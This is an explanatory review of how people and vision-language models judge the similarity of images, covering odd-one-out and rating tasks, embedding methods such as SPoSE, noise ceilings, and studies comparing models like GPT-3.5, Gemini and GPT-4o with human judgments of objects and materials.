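# How vision-language models and people judge image similarity, and whether the models' explanations can be trusted

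## How is image similarity measured in people and in models?

Psychologists have long studied the mind by asking people how alike things are. They show people two or three pictures, ask how similar they are or which one does not belong, and use thousands of answers to infer which properties people notice and care about. Researchers now ask the same questions of vision-language models, which are language models that take both images and text as input, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Comparing the models' answers with people's is useful when a model judges images in place of a person, as when it searches a photo collection or grades the output of an image generator. A model can also state a reason for its choice, called a rationale. Whether the rationale describes what produced the choice is a separate question from whether people would have made the same choice.

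### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

A language model works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each stored as a long list of numbers) and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Pictures have to be converted into a form it can process. In the usual design, software cuts the picture into a grid of small patches, and an image encoder, a neural network already trained on a very large number of pictures, turns the patches into lists of numbers. A small connecting network then converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture as extra tokens alongside the question and answers in ordinary text, such as "the second image".

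A model receives three pictures as three consecutive stretches of input, so its answer can depend on which picture comes first. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the models each pair of images in both orders and averaged the two scores.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest task is pair rating, in which an observer sees two images and rates their similarity with a number. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected ratings for six sets of 120 photographs (animals, fruits, furniture and so on) on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each set contains 7,140 pairs, and ten people rated each pair. A similarity matrix records the average rating for each pair in a table with a row and a column for every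 image.

In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer sees a reference image and two others, and picks the one more like the reference. Guessing gives the expected answer 50% of the time. The format suits cases with a natural reference. For example, Wang and colleagues used it on the output of image-editing and 3D programs, where the reference was either the program's input image or its intended output.

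In the odd-one-out task, the observer sees three images (a triplet), none of which serves as a reference, and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to picking the most similar pair. Random guessing is correct one time in three.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer the two choice tasks to ratings. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) points out that triplets don't require people to interpret a scale in the same way or put a number on similarity. Two people may rate the same pair of images 7 and 5, yet still agree that a candelabra is the odd one out beside a cat and a dog. Someone who picks image k as the odd one out has also judged i and j to be more alike than i and k, and more alike than j and k, so each triplet answer provides two comparisons, while a two-alternative choice provides one.

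Choices have drawbacks too. The same 120 images that make 7,140 pairs make 280,840 triplets, so experimenters can't ask about every triplet in a large set. A single choice also doesn't show how clear-cut the answer was. Muttenthaler and colleagues contrast the cat, dog and candelabra with a knife, a table and a candelabra, where sensible people may well disagree. An experimenter can only tell the easy triplet from the hard one by showing each to many people.

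### Alike in what respect?

None of these tasks has objectively correct answers. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means almost nothing unless one says in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the example of Mary saying that John is similar to Bill, which tells her listener nothing until she adds that both are avid chess players. Any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number of others, so counting matches cannot show how similar they are unless something restricts which properties count.

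Medin and colleagues accept the complaint but don't abandon similarity, because they think the respects shift in orderly ways that psychologists can study. In one experiment they review, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the experimenter gave pets as the context than when no context was given. People of different ages also choose different but valid respects. To explain why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and release it later.

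The psychologist Amos Tversky had earlier attacked the assumption that similarity is a kind of distance. The distance from a to b is the same as the distance from b to a, but, as Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, reported, people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, under which two short hops cannot add up to a very long way. Tversky's counterexample dates from the Cold War: Jamaica is like Cuba because of geography, Cuba is like Russia because of politics, and Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. In place of distance Tversky proposed the contrast model, which treats each object as a set of features:

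S(a, b) = θ · f(features of both) − α · f(features of a only) − β · f(features of b only)

Here f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose the features that the two countries share have a prominence of 5, those of North Korea alone 1 and those of China alone 4, and let θ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 3.7, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. Prominence and the weights both depend on the task and the context, so the similarity of the same two objects can change when either does.

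This complicates any comparison between models and people. When the two disagree, the model may have misperceived the pictures, or it may have compared them in a different respect, which is not a mistake. In the odd-one-out task, the third picture helps determine the respect in which the other two are compared. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. A tomato and a carton of milk go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are more similar. A tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock could go with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because both can be thrown. An experimenter can also name the respect, as Wang and colleagues did when they asked which of three images differed most in, for example, lighting or pose.

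### From choices to an embedding

A heap of separate choices does not yet describe how anyone sees objects. Researchers turn it into a description by fitting an embedding, which gives each image a list of numbers such that the images people tend to group together have lists that overlap. Fitting one requires a rule that links similarities to choices. Write s_ij for the similarity of images i and j. The usual rule is:

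P(k is the odd one out) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

The numerator contains the similarity of the two images that remain when people remove k. The more similar those two are, compared with the other pairs, the more likely people are to remove k. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in 2019, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses it too.

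In this approach, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists, which multiplies the two values on each dimension and adds up the products. In an invented example with two dimensions, redness and throwability, the tomato has values of 1.0 and 1.0, the lipstick 1.5 and 0.5, and the rock 0 and 1.0. The similarity of the tomato and the lipstick is 1.0 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. For the tomato and the rock it is 1.0, and for the lipstick and the rock it is 0.5.

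| Pair that stays together | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tomato and lipstick | 2.0 | 7.39 | rock | 0.63 |
| tomato and rock | 1.0 | 2.72 | lipstick | 0.23 |
| lipstick and rock | 0.5 | 1.65 | tomato | 0.14 |

So about 63 people in 100 should discard the rock. The rule allows for disagreement, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately pooled two causes of it. The same person may answer a triplet differently at another time, and different people may decide in different ways. Adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling them to 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 would raise the rock's probability to 0.84, because larger differences between the similarities make the choice more certain.

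To fit the embedding, a computer starts from random values and adjusts them until the rule gives high probability to the choices people made. The method of Zheng and colleagues, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), adds two constraints. No value may be negative, so each one can represent how much of some property an object has. A penalty on the total of all the values also drives most of them to zero or close to it, so the embedding is "sparse", meaning that each object has only a few strong properties. Zheng and colleagues ended up with 49 dimensions, of which a typical object used 14. Nobody listed these properties in advance, but many have an obvious meaning, such as animal, food, made of metal, or red.

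The dot product can represent Tversky's three-country example. If Jamaica scores 1 for "Caribbean" and 0 for "communist", Cuba 1 and 1, and Russia 0 and 1, the similarities are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. The dot product cannot reproduce the asymmetry between North Korea and China, because s_ij always equals s_ji. But that asymmetry cannot appear in the odd-one-out task, because the question has no direction.

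Most work in this area draws its human data from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 online workers, using one photograph of each object. The workers saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but did not say what should make it odd. Workers took a median of 2.8 seconds per choice and earned ten cents for every twenty choices. The researchers threw out about 15% of the raw answers, from workers who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or gave inconsistent ages. The data cover less than half of one percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but any two objects appeared together about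 eight times on average.

From these judgments SPoSE produced 66 dimensions, where the first 1.46 million had produced 49. The number depends on the method and the amount of data, so it is not a count of the properties that people have in mind. SPoSE's penalty is lower when similar dimensions are merged. If two objects both score 1 on two identical dimensions, those dimensions add 1 + 1 = 2 to their similarity, and one merged dimension with scores of 1.41 adds the same 2 at a 29% lower penalty. With more data, SPoSE separates some of the merged dimensions, as it did with "plant-related" and "green". *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a different method that predicts unseen choices almost as well with only 35 dimensions (63.97% against 64.12%). According to *VICE* (2022), which introduced another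 alternative to SPoSE, between 6 and 11 dominant dimensions per object account for most of the predictive performance. The labels are also interpretations, because one member of the THINGS team inspected all 66 dimensions and named them by hand, although for the earlier 49 that person's labels mostly agreed with those of participants.

A vision-language model can take the same test. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave millions of THINGS triplets to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and fitted SPoSE to its answers. If a model's internals are open, researchers can instead compare the lists of numbers it computes for each image and count the image outside the closest pair as the odd one out, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with older vision networks. The two methods can give quite different results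 for the same model, so a statement about how a model judges similarity is incomplete without the method used. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two.

### What counts as a good score

Whether an agreement rate of 60% is good depends partly on the rate expected from guessing, which differs between tasks. Guessing would produce agreement one time in three in the odd-one-out task and one time in two in a two-alternative choice. A rate of 60% is therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement in the odd-one-out task, but only 20% of the way in the two-alternative choice.

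The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people disagree about the same triplet. A predictor that gives one answer per triplet does best by always choosing the most popular answer. To estimate the ceiling, researchers show the same triplets to many people, find the share who gave the most popular answer to each, and average those shares. Zheng and colleagues did this with 614 triplets, each with at least 20 usable answers, and got 67.3%. Two further sets in the later THINGS data gave 67.7% and 68.7%. SPoSE's score of 64.1% is therefore close to the best possible.

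How close 64.1 is to 67.7 depends on the calculation. Dividing the first by the second gives 95%, but random guessing would score 49% by the same method. Subtracting the chance score from both numbers before dividing gives 90%. Du and colleagues use the first method, while *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* corrects for chance.

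A ceiling also depends on whether it measures variation between people or within one person. When the same person saw the same triplet twice within a few minutes, the ceiling rose to 86.3%. Hebart and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound, since some workers may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data must come from stable differences between individuals, so a model of one particular person could in principle beat 68%. The ceilings are slightly too high, because the calculation always takes whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample.

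For graded data such as ratings or response times, researchers often measure split-half reliability by dividing the participants into two groups, averaging each group's answers, and correlating the two sets of averages. In an experiment from *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched displays for an object that differed from the rest, and slow searches indicated similar objects. Across all 496 pairs of objects, the average times of even- and odd-numbered participants correlated at 0.91. Reliability varies a great deal with the pictures. Peterson and colleagues reported 0.90 for their animals and 0.57 for their fruits, so a model that explained 53% of the variation in people's ratings would be doing poorly on the animals but about as well as possible on the fruits.

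Many studies compute the correlation between matching cells of a similarity matrix from people and one from a model. Researchers can build such a matrix from choices as well as ratings. Zheng and colleagues tested people on all 17,296 possible triplets of 48 objects, and defined the similarity of two objects as the proportion of times people grouped them together when both appeared in a triplet. The matrix that SPoSE predicted correlated with this one at 0.899, but SPoSE correctly predicted only 59.2% of the individual choices on the same triplets. Both results can hold because each cell averages roughly 115 judgments across 46 different third objects, which cancels out most of the noise. A matrix correlation near 0.9 is therefore compatible with frequent disagreement on single trials, and is not directly comparable to an accuracy figure.

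Human consensus is the probability that two randomly drawn human answers to the same trial agree. Wang and colleagues compute it by squaring each image's share of the votes and summing the squares. If five people split their votes 3, 1 and 1 among three images, consensus is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. A model that picks the most popular image agrees with 0.60 of the raters. It exceeds human consensus because it never chooses a less popular image, which doesn't require superhuman insight.

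In general, the sum of the squared shares can never exceed the largest share, because each squared share is at most that share multiplied by the largest one. The two are equal only when every image that got any votes got the same number. Consensus is therefore a reference point, the score one ordinary person would get against another, rather than an upper limit. The limit is the average share of the favourite, which is how the THINGS researchers calculate their noise ceiling. Wang and colleagues report a consensus of 67.5% on their odd-one-out test. This is within a percentage point of the THINGS ceiling, but the two numbers measure different things and their closeness is a coincidence.

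Small panels also inflate consensus, because the formula can pair a vote with itself. When five people split 3, 1 and 1, the formula gives 0.44, but only three of the ten possible pairs of people agree, which is 0.30.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

These measures all score the choice but not the reason given for it. A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the choice, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a model picks the rock as the odd one out and writes that the tomato and the lipstick are both red. Nearly everyone would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model picked the rock because it came third. The rationale "I picked the third image because it was third" would then be faithful, but readers would find it absurd. Agreement with people does not establish faithfulness, since a model could match the majority on every triplet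 and misreport its reasons each time. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the lipstick's colour or the rock's position and see whether the choice changes.

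## Do models group everyday objects as people do?

An early study of this question used a language model that could not take images. In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) gave GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, 1.46 million of the THINGS triplets that people had answered, with the objects' names in place of the photographs. Because the model strongly favoured certain positions in the list, they asked each question in all six possible orders and kept the most frequent answer. The embedding they fitted to these answers had 39 dimensions, and more than half of them correlated above 0.5 with a similarly labelled human dimension, such as food or animals. The human dimensions that GPT-3.5 captured worst included "red", "colorful" and "wood/brownish", which is unsurprising because the model was given only names.

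The similarity matrix from GPT-3.5's embedding correlated with human ones at 0.42, about 60% below the score of an embedding fitted to other human answers. McKnight and Fyshe also replaced a quarter of the human answers with GPT-3.5's, which lowered the score by less than 10%. But when they added GPT-3.5's answers to a set of human ones, the result was worse than with the human answers alone, at every proportion they tested, down to one human answer in eight. Random errors would have averaged out over so many triplets, so GPT-3.5 must have differed from people systematically.

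### 4.7 million trials, repeated on two models

Du and colleagues repeated all 4.7 million human trials with two models. GPT-3.5 again received text, this time object names with short definitions from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which Google released in December 2023, received three photographs side by side and almost the same instructions as the human participants. Both models had to answer before explaining. Du and colleagues used a single wording of the question for each model and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.01, close to the minimum.

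They then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices and got 66 dimensions for both, the same number as for people. This match means little, because they tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each system. To measure how much of each system's behaviour the dimensions captured, they used the embeddings to predict choices held back from the fitting.

| Whose choices | Input | Choices predicted | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling | Share after subtracting chance |
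| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | names and definitions | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | photographs | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | photographs | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

The 63.4% for Gemini means that an embedding fitted to Gemini's choices predicted 63.4% of its other choices. Like the other figures, it doesn't measure agreement with people. If a model sorted objects strictly by colour, an embedding could predict its choices very well, but people would often choose differently. The correlations that Du and colleagues report for a set of 48 objects (0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people) have the same limit. Each compares the similarity matrix that an embedding predicts with the matrix from the same model's, or people's, own choices.

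The human and model ceilings are not comparable with each other either. The human ceiling reflects disagreement between individuals. To get the model ceilings, Du and colleagues gave the same model each of 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times and measured how often it gave the same answer. At a temperature of 0.01 a model should nearly always give the same answer, so ceilings of 65.1% and 73.8% are surprisingly low and hard to interpret.

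After subtracting chance, the embeddings capture about three quarters of what is predictable in the models' choices and about nine tenths of what is predictable in people's. Something other than the objects' properties probably influenced the models, possibly the order in which the objects appeared. SPoSE stores numbers for each object, so it cannot represent a preference for whichever object comes first, and McKnight and Fyshe had found a strong preference of this kind in GPT-3.5.

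### Which dimensions match

People can make sense of most of the models' dimensions. Ten of the researchers looked at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and described in one or two words what they had in common. The lead authors then chose the final label. They judged 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions easy to interpret, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones. To check whether SPoSE would produce sensible-looking dimensions from any input, they gave each object a list of random numbers, generated 4.7 million choices from those lists and fitted SPoSE to them. The resulting dimensions had no discernible meaning. They also tried SimCLR, a network trained on pictures without labels or text. It yielded 32 dimensions, nearly all of them visual, and very few concerned what an object is or what it is for.

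Du and colleagues then correlated every model dimension with every human dimension across the 1,854 objects. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated with a human one above 0.4, and so did 31 of GPT-3.5's. This is far more than unrelated dimensions would produce by chance, but 0.4 is a loose standard for a match, since one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Gemini's count also covers only its own dimensions, so a human dimension that Gemini lacks does not lower it.

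Some of the imperfect matches arise because people and models divide objects up differently. People have one dimension for fluids, while Gemini has one for fluids and another for containers. The human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" both overlap with a single Gemini dimension for insects. GPT-3.5 makes finer distinctions between categories than people do, separating wild animals from livestock, fruits from vegetables, and frozen treats from hot drinks. People can recognise vegetables even though they have no "vegetable" dimension, and Du and colleagues point out that they may group them under food.

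The clearest gap is colour. The human embedding has separate dimensions for white, red, black, green, yellow, orange and sand-coloured objects. Gemini has one for "colourful" and one that mixes green with plants, and GPT-3.5 has none. In one triplet, people chose mainly by "red" and GPT-3.5 mainly by "protective", according to a score that estimates how much each dimension contributed to a choice. When Du and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to focus on redness or colour, it switched to the human answer, so in that example at least, it could use colour but did not do so unprompted. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text reproduce the features of human concepts that do not depend on the senses or on bodily action, but not those that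 do.

Gemini was given the pictures, and Du and colleagues argue that it therefore has visual dimensions that GPT-3.5 lacks. They give four examples: "grainy", "round/curvature", "serried/stacked" and "dense/many small things". But when they asked a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to name these dimensions from the top pictures for each, they marked all four of its labels as inconsistent with their own. For "round/curvature" it proposed "obsolete technology". Du and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the newer model's weakness at naming abstract themes. They may be right, but a set of round gadgets could fit either label, and an embedding can't show which property made the older model group them.

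### Comparing the choices directly

A direct comparison with people requires choices by both on the same triplets. Du and colleagues used 48 objects for which people had answered every possible triplet. From each system's choices they built a similarity matrix and correlated it with the human one. They then corrected for noise:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of model × reliability of people)

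Here reliability is a system's split-half correlation with itself. If the raw correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

Du and colleagues report that language and vision-language models resembled people more closely than purely visual networks did. They show the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini only in a bar chart, but for two small open models from 2024 they give correlations with human similarities of 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which was given the pictures, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which was given the descriptions. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in human similarities unexplained, and a matrix correlation can be that high even if the model and people often disagree on single triplets. In a preliminary test on 2,171 triplets, they counted how often two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreed with people, and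 still found notable differences.

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of people looking at photographs of scenes. Gemini's embedding matched local patterns of activity about 85% as well as the human embedding did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. Neither model had seen those scenes, so the researchers estimated the dimension values from CLIP, a network that links pictures to text. Part of the match may therefore come from CLIP, although CLIP on its own did worse than Gemini's embedding.

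### How much the object names give away

The title of Du and colleagues' paper calls the models' object concepts "human-like". Nearly half of GPT-3.5's dimensions matched human ones, even though it was given no pictures. A person can pick the odd one out of a cat, a dog and a candelabra from the names alone. If most THINGS triplets are like that, agreement with people mainly shows that a model can identify objects and their categories.

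Pair ratings allow a more direct check, because people and models can rate the same objects as words or as pictures. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of pictures showing 55 kinds of object. One set of pictures showed the objects cut out on a grey background, and the other used natural photographs from THINGS. They compared the ratings with distances in the human SPoSE embedding using a rank correlation, which measures only whether two systems put the pairs in the same order from most to least alike. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, extended the test to newer models.

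| Model | What it rated | Grey background | Natural photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Vision (2023) | pictures | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4-Vision (2023) | its own descriptions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | pictures | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | its own descriptions | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Llama-4 (2025) | pictures | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | pictures | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Vision-language models have improved, but their early scores were modest. AlexNet, an image-classifier design from 2012, scored 0.56 on the natural photographs when trained on a suitable set of pictures, which is higher than GPT-4-Vision and about level with Llama-4.

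The models matched people more closely when they rated the names of objects than when they rated photographs. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with the human picture-based distances at 0.75 for names and 0.69 for photographs. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.69 for names and 0.61 for photographs. The match with people also improved when the model first described each picture and then rated only the descriptions (the "own descriptions" rows in the table), even though a description leaves out most of what a picture contains.

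Ogg and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may process images less well than text, or the human embedding may describe kinds of object rather than particular pictures, so visual detail helps little in predicting it. The human data support the second explanation, though the first could also be true. Eight people who rated only the words produced distances that correlated with the picture-based ones at 0.73, almost the same as GPT-5-mini, even though they rated how related two things are rather than how similar. A monkey and a banana, for example, are related but not much alike.

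Information about appearance brings models somewhat closer to people. Du and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's internal representations of the dictionary-style definitions with its representations of another model's descriptions of the actual photographs. With the descriptions, the correlation with people rose from 0.49 to 0.53 and a colour dimension appeared. Gemini's lead over GPT-3.5 in matching dimensions, 42 to 31, also suggests that appearance matters, although the two models differ in far more than access to pictures.

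"Human-like" is a fair description of how the models sort objects into kinds, but a much less well-supported one of how they see them. Du and colleagues say that the models' representations are not identical to people's and acknowledge that testing only two models is a limitation. They consider the effect of using a single prompt negligible for their overall conclusions. Their own example gives some reason for doubt, because a phrase about colour reversed GPT-3.5's answer, and so does the word-order effect that McKnight and Fyshe had to cancel out. The broad categories would probably survive a change of wording, but the finding that colour is missing might not, because it depends on which features a model uses when nobody tells it what to compare.

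### Where the categories don't settle the answer

If models match people's choices mainly because they know what kind of object each picture shows, they should match people best when two of the three pictures plainly belong together. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) built a set of triplets called Levels that separates these cases. A class-boundary triplet has two pictures from one category and one from another, such as two dogs and a teapot. A fine-grained triplet has three pictures from the same category, so knowing the category doesn't help with the choice. A coarse-grained triplet has three pictures from three different categories, as most random THINGS triplets do. The researchers collected answers from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet, and told them that they could choose by meaning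 or appearance.

A revised version of the paper adds tests of two Google models from 2025. These models received the three pictures in sequence and had to answer before explaining. Each score in the table is the share of triplets on which a model chose the same picture as most people did.

| Triplet type | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human reliability | Best human-trained vision network | Median human response time |
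| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse-grained | 55.0% | 61.3% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 3.25 s |
| Fine-grained | 58.8% | 61.3% | 65.9% | 62.9% | 3.07 s |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% | 94.2% | 2.04 s |

As predicted, both models match the majority about nine times in ten at class boundaries and only about six times in ten elsewhere. People also agree with each other much less on the harder triplets, so the drop is not entirely due to the models.

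Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on coarse-grained triplets, close to the human reliability score of 61.9%, but that score, like human consensus, is not an upper limit. The researchers calculated reliability by removing one person at a time and checking whether that person agreed with the majority of the other four. Suppose five people split their votes 3, 1 and 1. The three who voted for the favourite agree with the remaining majority and the other two don't, so human reliability is 60%. A model that picks the favourite scores 100% on the same triplet.

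The vision networks in the table show that a model can score higher than the human figure. Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a "teacher" network to the human THINGS judgments, used it to label about ten million new triplets, and then trained ordinary vision networks to reproduce those labels. On coarse-grained triplets, one network rose from 35.5% to 68.6%, seven points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. These networks contain no chatbot, so the pictures contain the information needed to match people more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently did not use that information as most people do. The same training helped less on fine-grained triplets, where the best network was less than two points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

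Ogg and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different task. GPT-4o's ratings of natural photographs correlated with the human distances at 0.59 for pairs within a broad category, such as two animals, but at 0.36 for pairs that crossed categories. In the word ratings, people rated an eye, an ear or a finger as related to most animals, but most models rated these pairs as nearly unrelated. Part of the drop in correlation is statistical, because the models rated most cross-category pairs close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate.

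The Gemini models in the Levels test are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better on the same triplets. However, newer models still don't match people on image-based psychology tests in general. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people on a large collection of these tests, most of which do not concern similarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 58% of the variation in average human answers, GPT-5.2 for 47% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 45%, against a human reference of 95%.

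People also differ in how hard they find a triplet, and a score based on the majority choice ignores this. In Levels, people took longer over triplets on which they disagreed, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.44 depending on the type. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the vision networks were uncertain about the same triplets. They turned the three pairwise similarities into probabilities and computed the entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all three are equally likely. The tomato, lipstick and rock example has probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Its entropy is 1.3 bits out of a possible 1.6, so it counts as fairly hard.

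Before the extra training, the networks' entropy had almost no correlation with human response times on coarse-grained triplets (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. On class-boundary triplets, they were already between 0.21 and 0.43 before the extra training. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not calculate these correlations for Gemini, which answered with a single word and gave no similarities.

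A chatbot's answers to a repeated question may vary too little to show how uncertain it is. Ogg and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini 24 times on the word ratings, under a different name each time, such as "Ms. Olson", to simulate different participants. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, agreement was 0.95 among the runs and 0.49 among the eight people. GPT-5-mini's average ratings matched the human average better than any other model's, but its simulated participants showed almost none of the variation found among real people.

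## Do they agree with people about material, texture and colour?

A model that can name objects can pick the odd one out of two dogs and a teapot from the names alone, but names help much less with surfaces. For *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025), Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues collected 1.87 million human judgments about close-up photographs of 200 materials, from algae and brass to fleece and zinc. They also used word statistics from large collections of text to estimate how similar the materials' names are in meaning. By that measure, the names accounted for only 11% of the variation in how similar people found the pictures. A model that matches people on materials must therefore rely mostly on how the pictures look.

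The task was a two-alternative forced choice. As with objects, people's choices depended on the alternative. They matched chrome with moonstone when the other choice was paper, but not when it was tin. Schmidt and colleagues fitted SPoSE to the choices and got 36 dimensions, which 20 other people then named. The names included "mineral", "viscous", "grainy", "metallic" and many colours. The embedding predicted 71.9% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 73.8%. Schmidt and colleagues think colour matters more for materials than for most objects, since people can tell water from wine by colour alone.

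### GPT-4o and 32 materials on one shape

Wijntjes and Zhao (2025), in *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, gave the odd-one-out task to 18 people and to GPT-4o. The pictures all showed the same three-dimensional shape, in 32 different materials, so neither people nor the model could choose by the kind of object. The study used 1,193 of the 4,960 possible triplets. GPT-4o agreed with the human choices on 47% of them, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

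Wijntjes and Zhao presented this work as a conference poster, and Delft University of Technology's record for it lists an abstract but no full paper. The abstract doesn't report how often people agreed with each other, which makes the 47% hard to interpret. GPT-4o did nearly as well as another person would have if two people typically agree on half of these triplets, but much worse if they agree on 70%.

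A few conspicuous pictures could also account for the whole result. For both people and GPT-4o, the same six materials stood apart from the other 26. In a random sample, 39% of triplets contain exactly one of those six. If GPT-4o and the participants agreed on 68% of those triplets and only at the chance rate on the rest, their overall agreement would still be 47%.

To see which materials each side grouped together, Wijntjes and Zhao used soft ordinal embedding. This method gives each picture a position in a space, using only information about which distances are larger than which. If an observer removes picture k from a triplet, pictures i and j should be closer to each other than either is to k:

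d_ij < d_ik and d_ij < d_jk

A computer starts from random positions, adds up a penalty for every inequality that fails, and moves the points to reduce the total. For the first inequality the penalty is:

max(0, d_ij + δ − d_ik)²

Here δ is a small margin by which the inequality has to hold. If δ is 0.1, d_ij is 1.0 and d_ik is 0.8, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, and it falls to zero once d_ik reaches 1.1. Rotating the resulting space leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes have no meaning, unlike SPoSE's dimensions. Researchers instead look at which pictures lie close together.

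A six-dimensional embedding accounted for all of GPT-4o's choices, while the human choices fitted their own embedding much less well. Wijntjes and Zhao infer that GPT-4o was more self-consistent than the people were. It probably was, since random answers to 1,193 triplets would be very hard to fit perfectly. But the human choices came from 18 people, so disagreements between them count as inconsistency, while GPT-4o's choices all came from one model. As with the embeddings of everyday objects, a good fit to a model's choices doesn't mean that people would choose the same way.

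The six dimensions do not necessarily correspond to six properties that GPT-4o compared. In *Material fictions*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Zhao, Stumpel and colleagues (2026) write that the method needs 2 × d × n × log₂ n triplets for n pictures in d dimensions. For 32 pictures, that is 320 triplets per dimension, or 1,920 for six dimensions, well above 1,193. Extra dimensions also improve the fit to the choices already collected, whether or not they correspond to anything the observer used. In *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy*, Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022) therefore proposed adding a dimension only if it significantly improves the prediction of triplets. Zhao and colleagues tested their own embeddings on held-out choices by people who compared AI-generated pictures of 32 materials on a fixed shape. Two dimensions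 predicted these choices best, with an accuracy of about 70%. The GPT-4o abstract reports no such check.

### Do people ignore colour?

Translucent materials lay close together in the human embedding and far apart in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's embedding also had a clear cluster of colourless materials, which the human one lacked. Wijntjes and Zhao conclude that computers use colour to judge materials and that people do not. They speculate that people see materials partly as things to handle, which makes colour irrelevant.

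As a general claim about people, this conflicts with the far larger study by Schmidt and colleagues, in which colour was prominent. The two results are compatible if people use colour when it is informative. In photographs of natural materials, colour helps to identify the material, as green does for jade, but the same plastic on a rendered shape can be any colour. The 32 descriptions that Zhao and colleagues used for their own pictures include black phenolic and red phenolic, which are the same kind of plastic, so someone asked to compare materials has good reason to ignore the difference in colour.

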